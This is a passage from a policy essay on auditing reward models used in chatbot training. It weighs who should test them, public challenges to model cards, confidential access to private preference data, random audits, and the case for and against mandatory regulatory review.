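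The company that trains or sells the chatbot should run the most expensive checks, rather than the lab that published the reward model. The company chooses the policy, the training prompts and the stopping point, so only it can test the reward model in that combination. It also has the money to run these checks and can keep a bad chatbot from reaching the public. The lab still has to state which tests it ran and which it didn't.

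Hosting platforms could help get a model card corrected after someone finds a fault in it. An outsider who finds one can now open a discussion on the model's page, but the developer may not reply. Hugging Face could show serious challenges in a fixed place at the top of the card, alongside the test code and the developer's answer. The developer shouldn't be able to delete the entry. The platform wouldn't have to decide who was right, but it would need a quick way to remove spam and attacks by competitors.

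NTIA suggests that companies could disclose sensitive information only to groups trusted to protect it, including government. Such a group could have searched the private preference data for Skywork's V2 models without publishing it. NTIA also points to the public databases that US agencies run for company accounts and adverse drug reactions. A similar register for reward models could list failures found after release, even if the developer had stopped maintaining the card.

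Checking a random sample of releases in depth is enough. If an auditor selects 10% of releases, a developer who publishes nine models over three years has a 61% chance of having at least one inspected (1 − 0.9⁹). The developer can't know in advance which model card will need records to support it. Random selection also covers obscure models that academic testers would ignore, though a one-off release would usually go uninspected.

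### The case against mandatory review

Opponents of a legal requirement can point out that the most successful check so far needed no law. Lambert published his findings, and Skywork retrained its models within weeks. A formal review would have taken much longer. The FDA's target for a standard drug review is ten months, and NVIDIA released three reward models in about nine months, so each might be out of date before a reviewer finished. A regulator would also have to compete with AI companies for the few people who understand reward models well.

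A regulator's approval could make users less careful. Patients trust a medical AI device much more when told a regulator has approved it, and engineers may react similarly to an official mark. If the review covered only English chat, some would still use the model for code. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction could also publish unreviewed models on the same website, and a small lab might decide not to release weights because of the work review would require.

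These are good reasons not to require approval before anyone can publish a reward model, but they are weaker against a narrower rule that creates a legal power to inspect private records. Outsiders could search Skywork's first dataset, but not the private data behind its V2 models. Voluntary checking works best on developers who are already open, and the power to inspect would matter most for the others.

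A narrower rule could apply to companies whose chatbots have, say, more than a million users. They would have to keep the evidence for any reward model they used in training, as Workado must for its claims, and let a randomly assigned auditor inspect it after release, so the audit would not delay a launch. A university lab would have no new duties, and a company that had tested its chatbot properly would already have most of the records. The rule would miss a small company whose dangerous product has a few thousand users. It would also require auditors who can judge a policy training run, and few exist yet.
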